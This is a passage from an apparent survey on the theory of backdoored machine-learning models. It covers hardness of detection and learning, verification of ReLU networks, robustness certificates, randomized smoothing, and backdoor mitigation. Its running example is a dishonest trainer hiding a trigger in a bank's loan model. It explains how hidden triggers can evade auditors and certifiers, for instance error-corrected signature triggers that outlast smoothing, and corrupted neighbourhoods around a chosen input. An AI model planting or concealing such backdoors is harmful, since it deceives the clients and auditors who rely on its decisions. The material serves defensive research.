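An efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guessing, by the same kind of hybrid argument as before. Learning doesn't help the defender, because f is pseudorandom.

A computationally unlimited defender would win this same game almost every time. If a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class, the class contains at most 2^1,000,000 functions, so it can't shatter more than a million points. For n = 128, the formula gives a chance of losing below 10^(−31).

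The proof rules out a method that works for every circuit, but it doesn't show that triggers in typical networks are hard to catch. The attack also needs iO, so nobody can carry it out today. A defender with the original key K could win easily by computing C_K(x*) and comparing it with the model's answer. A client who can demand the trainer's records of how the model was built may therefore be able to catch triggers that are hidden in the finished model.

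### Checking the depth of a leaf

Decision trees have a defence that is much faster than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and branches left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf labelled 0 or 1. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf with probability 2^(−k), where k is the number of different bits read on the path to that leaf.

The defender looks only at the leaf that the given input reaches. For trees with at most s leaves, it rejects if

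2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s,

where the depth counts the different bits on the path. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, it rejects inputs that reach a leaf at depth 17 or more. A balanced tree of this size has a depth of about 10.

Honest inputs rarely go that deep. At most s leaves have a probability of δ/s or less, so a random input reaches one of them with probability of at most δ. A trigger, however, must go deep in f*. Both f and f* give a constant answer on the leaf that x* reaches, and these answers differ. The two functions therefore disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and the fraction of such inputs is at least

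2^(−depth in f) × 2^(−depth in f*).

This can't exceed ε. The attacker chose f before the referee drew x*, so x* probably reaches a shallow leaf in f, in which case it must reach a deep one in f*. The argument works for ε below δ²/s², which is 10^(−10) in the example.

The check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no examples. Known methods for learning decision trees need a number of examples or queries that grows at least in proportion to n.

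But the check relies on the uniform distribution. In real loan applications, income, age and address are correlated, and a path through 17 questions might be common. A bank could measure how often customers reach each leaf, but the proof wouldn't cover this, because it multiplies the two probabilities as if the bits were independent.

### The open case of shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if, like the depth check, it depends on how the function computes its answer. They want to find a natural class that has an efficient defence but no efficient learner. Their candidate is polynomial-size circuits whose depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, grows only like log n. These compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas.

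Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that if computing cube roots modulo the product of two secret primes is hard, then no efficient learner exists for this class, which rules out the general defence by learning and voting. The obfuscation attack doesn't settle the question either, because the attacker would need an obfuscator whose output is this shallow.

One idea for a defence is to watch the inputs of every gate and reject if some gate receives a combination that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats it. For four input bits, with ∨ for OR and products for AND, the original and backdoored functions are

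f = x₃x₄,
f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying out f* gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄, so the two differ only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for any number of bits n. On random inputs, every gate of f* receives each combination of input values with probability at least 1/8, however large n is, so nothing looks unusual when the trigger arrives. In the multiplied-out version, the term x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ equals 1 on the trigger but with probability only 1/2^(n−1) on a random input, so the defender would notice it. A defence might therefore have to rewrite the formula before checking it, but Christiano and colleagues don't know of a way to do this for all shallow circuits. The question also matters for neural networks, because a network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can be rewritten as a circuit of this kind.

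## Proofs that learning and verifying are themselves hard

Kearns and Valiant's result on shallow circuits belongs to a line of work, much older than the backdoor proofs, on whether someone who sees a function's outputs on many inputs can predict its outputs on others. If they can't, an auditor can't check a model by training a faithful copy of it, and the runtime defence based on learning and voting can't work either.

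Pseudorandom functions are the simplest case. Valiant pointed out in 1984, in the paper that introduced PAC learning, that no efficient program can learn them from examples. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that this remains true even if the learner can choose its own queries. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. If the secret seed has 128 bits, each labelled example typically rules out about half of the remaining wrong seeds, so 150 examples almost certainly leave only the right one, but finding it could still mean trying 3.4 × 10^38 seeds. If P equalled NP, an efficient program could find it, so every proof of this kind has to assume at least that P and NP differ.

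### Learning to decrypt

A pseudorandom function might need a complicated circuit, which leaves open whether simple functions are learnable. Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that even polynomial-size Boolean formulas are not learnable if RSA encryption is secure.

In RSA, Alice picks two large secret primes p and q and publishes their product N and an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a number x as

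y = x^e (mod N).

Because Alice knows p and q, she can compute a secret exponent d for which y^d = x (mod N). Now suppose some efficient learner A can predict from y whether x is odd or even, and is right slightly more than half the time. An eavesdropper who knows only N and e can use A to break the scheme:

1. Pick a random x, compute y = x^e (mod N) and note whether x is odd. This gives a correctly labelled example.
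2. Repeat until A has enough examples to produce a hypothesis h.
3. Intercept a message y and use h to guess whether the unknown x is odd.
4. Turn such guesses into the whole of x.

Step 4 uses a 1988 theorem by Alexi and colleagues. Multiplying y by 2^e gives an encryption of 2x (mod N). Since N is odd, 2x (mod N) is even if x is below N/2 and odd if x is above it. The eavesdropper can therefore use h's guess of this parity to learn which half of the range x lies in, then double again to learn which quarter, and so on. This is easy if h is always right, but the hard part of the theorem is making it work when h is only slightly better than chance.

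So far this shows only that decryption is hard to learn, and computing y^d normally takes a long chain of squarings. Kearns and Valiant therefore put the squarings into the example. The learner receives y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all modulo N. For a toy case, take N = 5 × 11 = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. The number x = 7 encrypts to y = 13, and the successive squares are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, decryption multiplies four of them:

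13 × 4 × 36 × 31 = 7 (mod 55).

A circuit of logarithmic depth can do this multiplication, and a polynomial-size formula can compute whatever such a circuit computes. The extra numbers don't weaken the encryption, because the eavesdropper could compute them anyway, but they do make each example long: about 4.2 million bits for a 2,048-bit N.

### Which auditors this stops

The eavesdropper can label examples only by picking x first. If the learner chose a y and asked for its label, the eavesdropper would have to decrypt y. The theorem therefore covers an auditor like the bank with its past applications, but not one with black-box access.

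Queries can help a learner considerably. Kearns and Valiant prove the same hardness for finite automata, simple machines that read their input one symbol at a time, but an algorithm by Dana Angluin learns these automata efficiently once it can also make queries. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Kharitonov, proves that queries don't help with formulas. The proof uses an encryption scheme that stays secure even against attackers who can decrypt other messages of their choice.

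An auditor with white-box access is in a different position again, because the formula contains d. Anyone who reads it can decrypt.

Similar results exist for neural networks. Servedio describes one by Naor and Reingold: five layers of majority gates can compute a pseudorandom function if factoring is hard. Another, by Klivans and Sherstov, needs only one hidden layer of threshold units feeding an AND, and assumes that a lattice problem is hard. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a different pseudorandom generator to construct hard-to-learn networks with one hidden layer. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) deals with a single unit whose output oscillates, like the cosines in the white-box backdoor.

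Ordinary training is itself an efficient learner, so it couldn't pick up any of these functions from examples. Someone has to build them in.

A 2014 paper derived several hardness results from a new assumption about random logic puzzles, but other researchers soon found an efficient algorithm that refuted the assumption.

### Checking a ReLU network

An auditor who has the weights can try to prove properties of the function directly, without having to learn it. For example, the bank might want to know whether the model could ever approve an application with an income below $10,000 and a requested amount above $500,000. In general, the auditor uses linear inequalities to specify a region of inputs and a range of outputs, then asks whether any input in the region gives an output in the range.

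Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. That makes it as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions an efficient program can check. They start from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, a list of n clauses such as "a or not-b or c". The task is to set the variables to true or false so that every clause holds. For this clause, the network computes

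t = ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c),  y = 1 − t.

With true encoded as 1 and false as 0, each clause of the puzzle gets a value y, which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. The network adds up these values for all n clauses. Its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so an efficient checker for networks would solve every such puzzle.

Inputs between 0 and 1 could spoil this. To exclude them, Katz and colleagues compute

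ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for each input x, where ε is tiny, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, the condition excludes nothing, since x = 0.5 gives 0. Requiring at least ε/2 repairs the proof. Only values within ε/2 of 0 or 1 then remain, and the output needs to come only close to n.

Each ReLU is either active or inactive. Once the auditor fixes the state of every ReLU, the rest is a linear problem that standard software solves quickly. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 such patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved properties of 45 networks of this size, prototypes for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Their program, Reluplex, lets ReLU constraints fail temporarily while it searches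 for a solution, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and notes that many of these splits are unnecessary.

These aircraft networks have only five inputs, so they are no guide to how well the method would work on a large model. But they show that NP-completeness alone doesn't protect a backdoor from detection.

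### Worst-case and average-case hardness

If P and NP differ, every efficient checker fails on some network. Different checkers may fail on different networks, and the failures may be rare. An example is three-colouring, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a graph so that no two joined points match. A random graph of 100 points, with each pair joined with probability 1/2, contains on average about 61,000 sets of four points that are all joined to one another. Any one of these sets rules out three colours, so a program that looks for one will almost always answer correctly and quickly.

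A dishonest trainer needs something stronger, namely a way to produce networks that are reliably hard to check, together with the secret answer. Cryptography provides this. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches λ bits to 2λ, and build a network that approves an application if

G(u) = t,

where G is the pseudorandom generator, u is part of the input and t is a fixed string in the weights. As before, s is a trigger if t = G(s), a random t almost certainly has no trigger, and no efficient program can tell the two cases apart, even by reading every weight. The auditor can plainly see the suspicious comparison in the network but can't determine whether anything will ever satisfy it.

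Nobody knows how to derive this kind of hardness from P ≠ NP. It is a stronger assumption, because it requires typical instances generated by a known procedure to be hard. For the lattice problems behind the white-box backdoors, solving random instances would mean solving the worst ones too. But these problems are not known to be NP-hard, so their hardness is not known to follow from P ≠ NP.

Another weakness of NP-hardness results about learning is that they usually fix the form of the answer. For example, an OR of three ANDs is hard to learn if the hypothesis must also be an OR of three ANDs, but easy to learn if the hypothesis can take another form. An auditor who only wants good predictions wouldn't care about the form. The cryptographic results hold for every form that an efficient program can evaluate.

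Cryptographers have also proved that efficient filters separate from the model can't catch every harmful input in the worst case.

### Detection as a statistical test

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ignored limits on computing time and asked how much data a detector needs. In their setting, an attacker may replace a fraction γ of the N training records with records from another distribution, and an ordinary procedure then trains the model. The detector sees the model and some clean records, and must decide whether the attacker interfered.

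They then help the detector by giving it the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible records, every detector does no better than guessing against some combination of clean data and attack. If there are X possible records, an error rate of α requires roughly

N ≥ √( βX · ln(1/(2α)) ),

where the clean and poisoned distributions are at least 1 − β apart in total variation distance. For β = 0.001 and α = 10%, a data set of 32 × 32 colour images would need at least 10^3697 records. The Adult data set of census records, which resembles a file of loan applications, would need about a billion and has about 49,000.

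The square root comes from the same effect as the birthday paradox. Suppose clean records are drawn uniformly from all possible records, and poisoned records are drawn uniformly from a secret subset containing 0.1% of them. Until some record appears twice, the two kinds of data look exactly alike. Knowing the attacker's method doesn't help unless the detector also knows the subset.

But nobody trains a classifier on uniformly random images, which contain nothing to learn. Real photographs have a lot of structure, which a detector can use. The definition also counts any sufficiently different training data as a backdoor, even if the model doesn't misbehave. So the theorem rules out a detector that works for all data and all attacks, but implies little about any particular data set. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases, and conclude that detectors must rely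 on assumptions about the data or the attacker.

They also prove that detection is possible when X, the set of possible records, is small enough. With 100 possible records and 10% of the data poisoned, their formula guarantees an error rate of 10% once there are about 3.8 million training records.

Their more practical criticism of existing work is that almost all published defences are tested only on backdoored models, so nobody knows how often these defences would wrongly flag a clean model.

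### Finding the circuit responsible

Instead of testing for a backdoor, an auditor could try to find the part of the network that produces a suspicious answer. In interpretability research, a circuit is a group of neurons that carries out some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find a circuit in a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers.

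A circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same answer as the full network on its own. Deciding whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons for a given input is NP-complete, and the problem remains hard for shallow networks. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even confirming a proposed circuit means checking all inputs.

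A circuit that reproduces the loan model's answers on past applications could leave out the entire backdoor, because the backdoor doesn't affect those answers. To find it, the auditor would need either a trigger to start from or a circuit that is correct on all inputs.

Some versions of the task are easier. Adolfi and colleagues show that an efficient program can find a circuit that gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. The program can delete neurons one at a time, running the network after each deletion, until the answer changes. The last neuron deleted is essential to the circuit that remained just before, though many others in that circuit may be superfluous. An auditor with a short list of suspect neurons can also test every combination of them, which takes about a million runs for 20 neurons.

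Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is reasonable because little is known about the structure of trained networks, and that the mixed results of existing methods fit their theorems. Those mixed results are weak evidence of hardness, since a method can also fail on an easy problem. An auditor also rarely needs the smallest circuit, and a somewhat larger one that includes the backdoor would do. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees despite these hardness results.

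| Result | Type of hardness | Auditor's access | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom functions (Servedio) | Average-case, if one-way functions exist | Chosen queries | Efficiently predicting new values |
| Boolean formulas (Kearns and Valiant) | Average-case, if RSA is secure | Random labelled examples | Efficient prediction even slightly better than guessing |
| Boolean formulas with queries (Angluin and Kharitonov) | Average-case, under number-theoretic assumptions | Chosen queries | Efficient, accurate prediction |
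| Properties of ReLU networks (Katz and colleagues) | Worst-case, if P ≠ NP | All weights | An efficient checker that is right about every network |
| Poisoned training data (Pichler and colleagues) | Statistical, with no limit on computation | Model, training data and clean distribution | A detector for all data and attacks, unless the training set is enormous or few records are possible |
| Smallest circuits (Adolfi and colleagues) | Worst-case, if P ≠ NP | All weights | An efficient method that always finds the smallest circuit |

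## What the proofs mean for certifying adversarial robustness

A bank that can't rule out a backdoor might instead ask for a guarantee that small changes to an application never change the decision. That guarantee would also exclude any backdoor triggered by small changes. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to this kind of guarantee too. Their argument is valid, but few known backdoors meet its premises, and it doesn't apply to several kinds of certificate.

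### What a certificate promises

A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate for an input x as a radius ε above zero within which the model is provably robust. A certifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate. A sound certifier may still fail to certify a robust model.

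A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. If the loan model wrongly refuses an applicant, a certificate guarantees only that it would also refuse all very similar applications. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model gets right and that have a certificate of a given radius.

A model can be robust without anyone being able to prove it. A linear classifier sgn(⟨w, x⟩ + b), however, is easy to certify even when it is fragile, because the distance from x to the decision boundary is exactly |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖.

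### A certifier would detect backdoors

Suppose that a training method, Train, always returns models that are robust at radius γ. Suppose also that it has a white-box undetectable backdoor whose triggers lie within γ of the original inputs. Let C be an efficient, sound certifier that reads a model and either accepts or refuses it, and let p be the probability that it accepts an honest model h. Then:

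1. C is an efficient program that reads models, so it is also an auditor. It must accept a backdoored model ĥ with probability at least p − ν, where ν is negligible.
2. Every input to ĥ has a trigger within γ, so ĥ is not robust, and C never accepts it.
3. So p − ν ≤ 0, and p is negligible.

A certifier that accepted 90% of honest models and no non-robust ones would have an advantage of 0.9 at detecting the backdoor. Allowing some mistakes doesn't help much, because a certifier that accepts non-robust models with probability s can accept honest models with probability at most s + ν, where ν is the maximum advantage at detecting the backdoor.

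The same reasoning covers certifiers that handle one input at a time. An auditor could draw a random application, ask for a certificate of radius γ and answer "honest" if it gets one. Because the backdoor is undetectable, this test must fail, so the certifier can issue such certificates for only a negligible fraction of inputs, even though they would be correct for the honest model. The argument doesn't limit certificates with a radius smaller than the trigger.

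Conversely, if an efficient, sound certifier accepts a training method's models reasonably often, that method can't have a white-box undetectable backdoor with triggers inside the certified radius. Goldwasser and colleagues write that their reasoning extends to any future robust training method. But it only applies if someone can build such a backdoor for that method, and they don't prove that this is always possible.

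### Which backdoors meet the premises

The cosine backdoor is white-box undetectable, but the honest models it imitates are not known to be robust. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that learning over random features doesn't prevent natural adversarial examples, though they cite some evidence that random hidden layers help. Bogdanov and colleagues report that outsiders can do better than the key holder at finding small perturbations that change the model's output. The honest models therefore aren't robust at the trigger's radius either, and a sound certifier should refuse to certify them there, with or without cryptography.

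Training the output layer to be certifiably robust, which the construction allows, doesn't change this. That layer is a linear classifier of the features φ(x). If we ignore the constant term, its decision boundary passes through the origin, so its certificate can cover a change in the features of at most ‖φ(x)‖. The backdoor turns φ(x) into −φ(x), a change of 2‖φ(x)‖, which is more than the certificate can cover.

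The signature backdoor works for any model, including a perfectly robust one, but it is only black-box undetectable, so it rules out only certifiers that can only query the model. A certifier that reads the weights can detect the signature verifier and refuse to certify the model, while still accepting honestly trained models.

The statistically undetectable backdoor concerns the opposite kind of robustness, which requires that very different inputs not produce nearly the same output. Pairs of inputs that violate this are called collisions. Honest networks of this type almost certainly contain them too, so a sound certifier must refuse all of these networks. A client might accept a weaker certificate, which states only that nobody knows a collision. But a certifier that never accepted a backdoored network could accept an honest one with probability at most Δ, the statistical distance between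 honest and backdoored networks.

The obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues do meet the premises. Obfuscating a robust network yields another robust network. If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, the backdoored version is white-box undetectable, so no efficient, sound certifier can certify these networks as robust from their weights alone. This impossibility result applies only to models that nobody can build in practice.

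### Certifying an average instead of the model

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, including one that contains a backdoor. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaces a classifier f with a classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate to many copies of x, runs f on each and returns the most common answer.

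Suppose there are two classes and f answers "approve" on a fraction p_A of noisy copies, where p_A is above one half. Then g answers "approve" for every input within distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 97.7%, R is 1.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues ask which f would lose the most "approve" answers when the input moves by δ. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of "approve" answers falls to

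Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Every other f does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumption about f. The radius is also the best possible for someone who knows only p_A. In practice nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from samples and the certificate has a small, adjustable chance of being wrong.

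Smoothing doesn't contradict the impossibility argument because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the original model f. Backdoor triggers still work on f, but those smaller than the certified radius R don't change g's prediction. The procedure issues certificates equally often for honest and backdoored models, as undetectability requires, and the certificates are correct for both.

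In the earlier example of the signature backdoor, an Ed25519 signature changes about 256 of an image's colour values by one level out of 255. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, this change has length √256/255, or about 0.06. That is well within the radius of 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images on ImageNet, a standard data set with 1,000 categories.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a version for models that output a number between −1 and 1. It averages f's outputs over the noisy copies instead of taking a vote. For two inputs at distance s, the noisy copies follow two overlapping bell curves, and the averages can differ by at most twice the total variation distance between them. This is at most about 0.8s/σ. (Their own bound is 3.84s/σ. The printed proof omits a cross term, but the bound is correct.)

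The proofs also show that smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of inputs and L limits how fast the true answer can change. This bound is weak. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the true answer ranges from −1 to 1, L must be at least 2/√d, so the bound is at least 4σ. At σ = 0.25, the noise level that Cohen and colleagues used for radius 0.5, the bound on the added error is at least 1, and the largest possible error is only 2.

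A client can measure the smoothed model's accuracy, which was 67% at σ = 0.25 in the 2019 experiments. But running the model can take a lot of computation. Estimating one average to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence takes about 152,000 evaluations of f, by the sampling bound of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Longer triggers and corrupted neighbourhoods

A trainer who knows σ can use triggers that are longer than the certified radius but still hard to see. For example, changing all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image by one level produces a change of length 1.5. By comparison, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet test images at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3.

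The trigger must also survive the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest protecting the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the verifier can recover the signature from a noisy copy. The redundancy makes the trigger longer. By Shannon's formula for noisy channels, sending 512 bits through noise with σ = 0.5 requires a change of length about 13, or roughly nine levels per colour value in an image of this size. Smoothing therefore makes the backdoor harder to hide but does not rule it out.

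*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a trainer can also choose an input in advance and corrupt the model's answers all around it. Snoogle could make the model approve every application that resembles one customer's. The model would then approve nearly all noisy copies of that application, so the smoothed model would approve it with a valid certificate, and the bank would make the loan. Average accuracy would barely change, because few real applications fall in that region.

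This attack shows that a bank worried about favouritism needs a guarantee that the model's decisions are correct, which no robustness certificate provides. Snoogle couldn't use the attack to run the profile-cleaning service, because it has to pick its customers before delivering the model.

### Networks built to be certified

Another approach is to limit how fast a network's outputs can change. A network F has Lipschitz constant L if

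‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

If F gives each class a score and the highest score exceeds the next by M, then M/(√2 · L) is a certificate for x. For example, with scores of 0.7 and 0.2 and L = 1, no change shorter than about 0.35 can alter the decision. Unlike smoothing, this certifies the network itself and takes only one run.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the whole network. For ordinary trained networks, this product is usually so large that the certificates are useless. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1 by design. L = 1 is then valid for the whole network, and training only has to produce large margins.

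*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Its networks use orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and also image shifts and absolute values, which never increase them. The results below are for ImageNet. The smoothing figures are from 2019, and each row uses settings chosen for its radius.

| Method | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
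|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Bounded layers (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Bounded layers (Hu and colleagues) | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A client can check these certificates without trusting the trainer, by multiplying each matrix by its transpose to see whether it is orthogonal and running the model to get the margins. The certifier succeeds on 41% of images at radius 0.14, so by the contrapositive of the impossibility argument, this training method can't have a white-box undetectable backdoor that works on every input with triggers that small. A signature verifier wouldn't work inside a network with L = 1, because it has to react when a single low bit changes, and that change can move the network's scores by at most 1/255.

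Triggers may still exist near images without a certificate, or outside the certified radius of images that have one. The method also doesn't cover the standard attention layers used in most language models, because those layers have no simple Lipschitz bound.

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) responds directly to the 2022 argument. A halfspace is the set of inputs on one side of a flat boundary, and log-concave distributions include the Gaussian. The paper gives a learning algorithm whose output has a specific structure that a verifier can check efficiently. An untrusted company can do all the training. The verifier rejects any model without that structure and runs a robustness test on the others, which is sound for models of this form. The deterministic version relies on complexity assumptions. If the client builds part of the model, which requires no training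 data, the guarantee doesn't need those assumptions but has a small chance of failing.

Both approaches avoid the impossibility result by restricting what the trainer may deliver. The client gets a property that is easy to check but loses some flexibility and, with current bounded networks, a good deal of accuracy.

### Asking the trainer for a proof

The impossibility argument assumes that the certifier sees only the finished model. The argument fails if the trainer must also supply a proof of robustness, because an honest trainer may be able to produce a valid proof that a dishonest one cannot, even if their models look alike.

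*Certified but Private* (2026) combines the existing robustness verifier CROWN with zero-knowledge proofs, so the owner of a private network can prove that the network is robust around a given input without revealing its parameters. A client who can only query the model then gets a certificate that queries alone could never provide.

Proofs about the training run are harder to produce. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), naive exact certification of training is intractable at scale, and existing methods each suit particular algorithms. The method in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) doesn't require the trainer to follow prescribed steps, but it certifies how well a model generalises to new data, which a backdoor need not affect.

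Other certificates cover attackers who don't control training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds randomness during training and use. It derives a joint guarantee against altered training data and altered inputs, and tests it on two small image data sets. The guarantee holds only if the trainer uses the randomized procedure, so it protects against poisoning but not against a dishonest trainer like Snoogle.

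### Robust models that are hard to find

Robust models can be hard to find as well as to recognise. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) consider four possible explanations for why known classifiers are so easy to fool: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

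They give evidence against the second explanation. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to identify one that is nearly as robust. With 2^d candidates, this is only on the order of d examples, though the search may take exponential time.

They then show that the third explanation is possible by constructing a task with two classes of points. In most directions, both classes have the same Gaussian distribution. In a few secret directions the classes are far apart, but their distributions there match many of the Gaussian's moments, which makes those directions hard to find. A simple linear rule classifies the points accurately, but small changes to the points can fool it. A robust rule also exists, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine it, but any statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find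 it.

This proof does not cover algorithms that use individual examples. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers them with a task that is hard for every efficient learner under a standard cryptographic assumption. The task has a robust classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the earlier task is also hard if continuous LWE is hard. Continuous LWE is the lattice-related problem on which they base their cosine backdoor.

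The proofs use artificial tasks, and they don't show that the same limits apply to image recognition. Humans seem to classify images robustly, which suggests that robust classifiers exist. Certified accuracy has also improved, and Hu and colleagues reached 81.7% at radius 0.14 on CIFAR-10, a data set of small images in ten categories. That radius is too small to show whether efficient training could approach human robustness.

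### Adversarial examples that are hard to find

Computational hardness can also protect a model. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) start with a classifier that has adversarial examples and change the task so that every genuine input carries a digital signature. The new classifier rejects any input with an invalid signature, so an attacker who alters the input has to forge one. An attacker with unlimited time could do this by exhaustive search, so adversarial examples still exist, but no efficient attacker can find them.

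Each input also carries its own verification key, so anyone can generate training examples. An error-correcting code protects the key, so an attacker would have to change a large share of the input to replace it. In another version, the classifier must always answer. Efficient attackers then almost never succeed, but attackers with unlimited computing power make it wrong about half the time.

Garg and colleagues point out that existing certificates assume an attacker with unlimited computing power. They suggest certifying robustness against efficient attackers instead, which could allow more models to pass. This would also avoid the impossibility argument, but it wouldn't protect the bank from Snoogle. If Snoogle adds a signature backdoor to a perfectly robust model, every input has an adversarial example, but no efficient attacker without the key can find one. A certificate of robustness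 against such attackers would therefore be true of the backdoored model, even though Snoogle could still use its key.

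## Proofs that a backdoor can be removed or prevented without being found

A bank that can't tell whether its loan model has a backdoor can still try to make any backdoor useless. Randomized smoothing can block small triggers, but a trainer can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers throughout the region around a chosen input. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues instead query the model on inputs from across the data distribution and use its outputs to compute the answer they want.

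### Correcting a program with its own answers

Their example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n. It is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and runs

P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) ).

If all three calls are right, the result is (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the majority answer. Addition is random self-reducible, which means anyone can turn a given question into random questions whose answers determine the answer to the original.

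If the three calls fail independently, a single try is right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. A vote over 11 tries is then wrong at most 22% of the time, over 101 tries about 1%, and over 301 tries about 0.003%. The 22% for 11 tries is higher than P's original 15% error rate, but the 15% is an average over all sums, and the vote also corrects the sums that P gets wrong every time.

A dishonest programmer, however, would concentrate the errors, for example by making P wrong whenever its first number is 595. For n = 10,000, this affects only one input in 10,000, but every attempt to compute 595 + 1,431 begins by calling P on one of those inputs. A defense against a malicious trainer must make each query, taken by itself, have the same distribution as ordinary data. The trainer then can't corrupt many of the queries without also lowering the model's average accuracy.

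### What counts as removing a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues treat a backdoor as any malicious choice among models with good average accuracy. A mitigator is an efficient procedure that can query the supplied model f and draw correctly labelled examples from the data distribution D. It is secure for a family of distributions if each D in the family has an ideal distribution of clean models such that, for every f with average error at most ε₀:

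1. the mitigator's output has nearly the ideal distribution, and
2. its average error is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The ideal distribution may depend on D but not on f, so the cleaned model is essentially the same whether the bank bought f from Snoogle or from an honest company. Vafa states this in terms of a simulator, a procedure that produces nearly the same answers from D alone. The cleaned model can still be wrong about some applications, but Snoogle cannot choose which ones.

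The model f only needs to be accurate on average, which the bank can check with on the order of 1/ε₀² examples. Mitigation must take far fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the bank could just discard f and train its own.

A global mitigator outputs a whole clean model. A local mitigator takes one input x* and returns only the clean model's answer to it, which can take far less computation. In both cases the attacker may choose x*, whereas the guarantee for distillation plus voting covers only random triggers. The new definition does, however, assume that the attacker has no control over D.

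### Finding the parities that matter

The global mitigator works on inputs that are lists of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the entries, such as x₂x₅x₉. The weights are called Fourier coefficients. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero coefficient has absolute value at least τ. For example, a decision tree that checks at most d entries of each input is τ-heavy with τ = 2^(1−d).

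Suppose the true labels are close to a τ-heavy function h. The mitigator then takes three steps:

1. Query f using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities with large coefficients without trying all 2^n of them.
2. Keep the parities whose coefficients in f are larger than about τ/2.
3. Estimate new coefficients for these parities from clean labelled examples, ignoring f.

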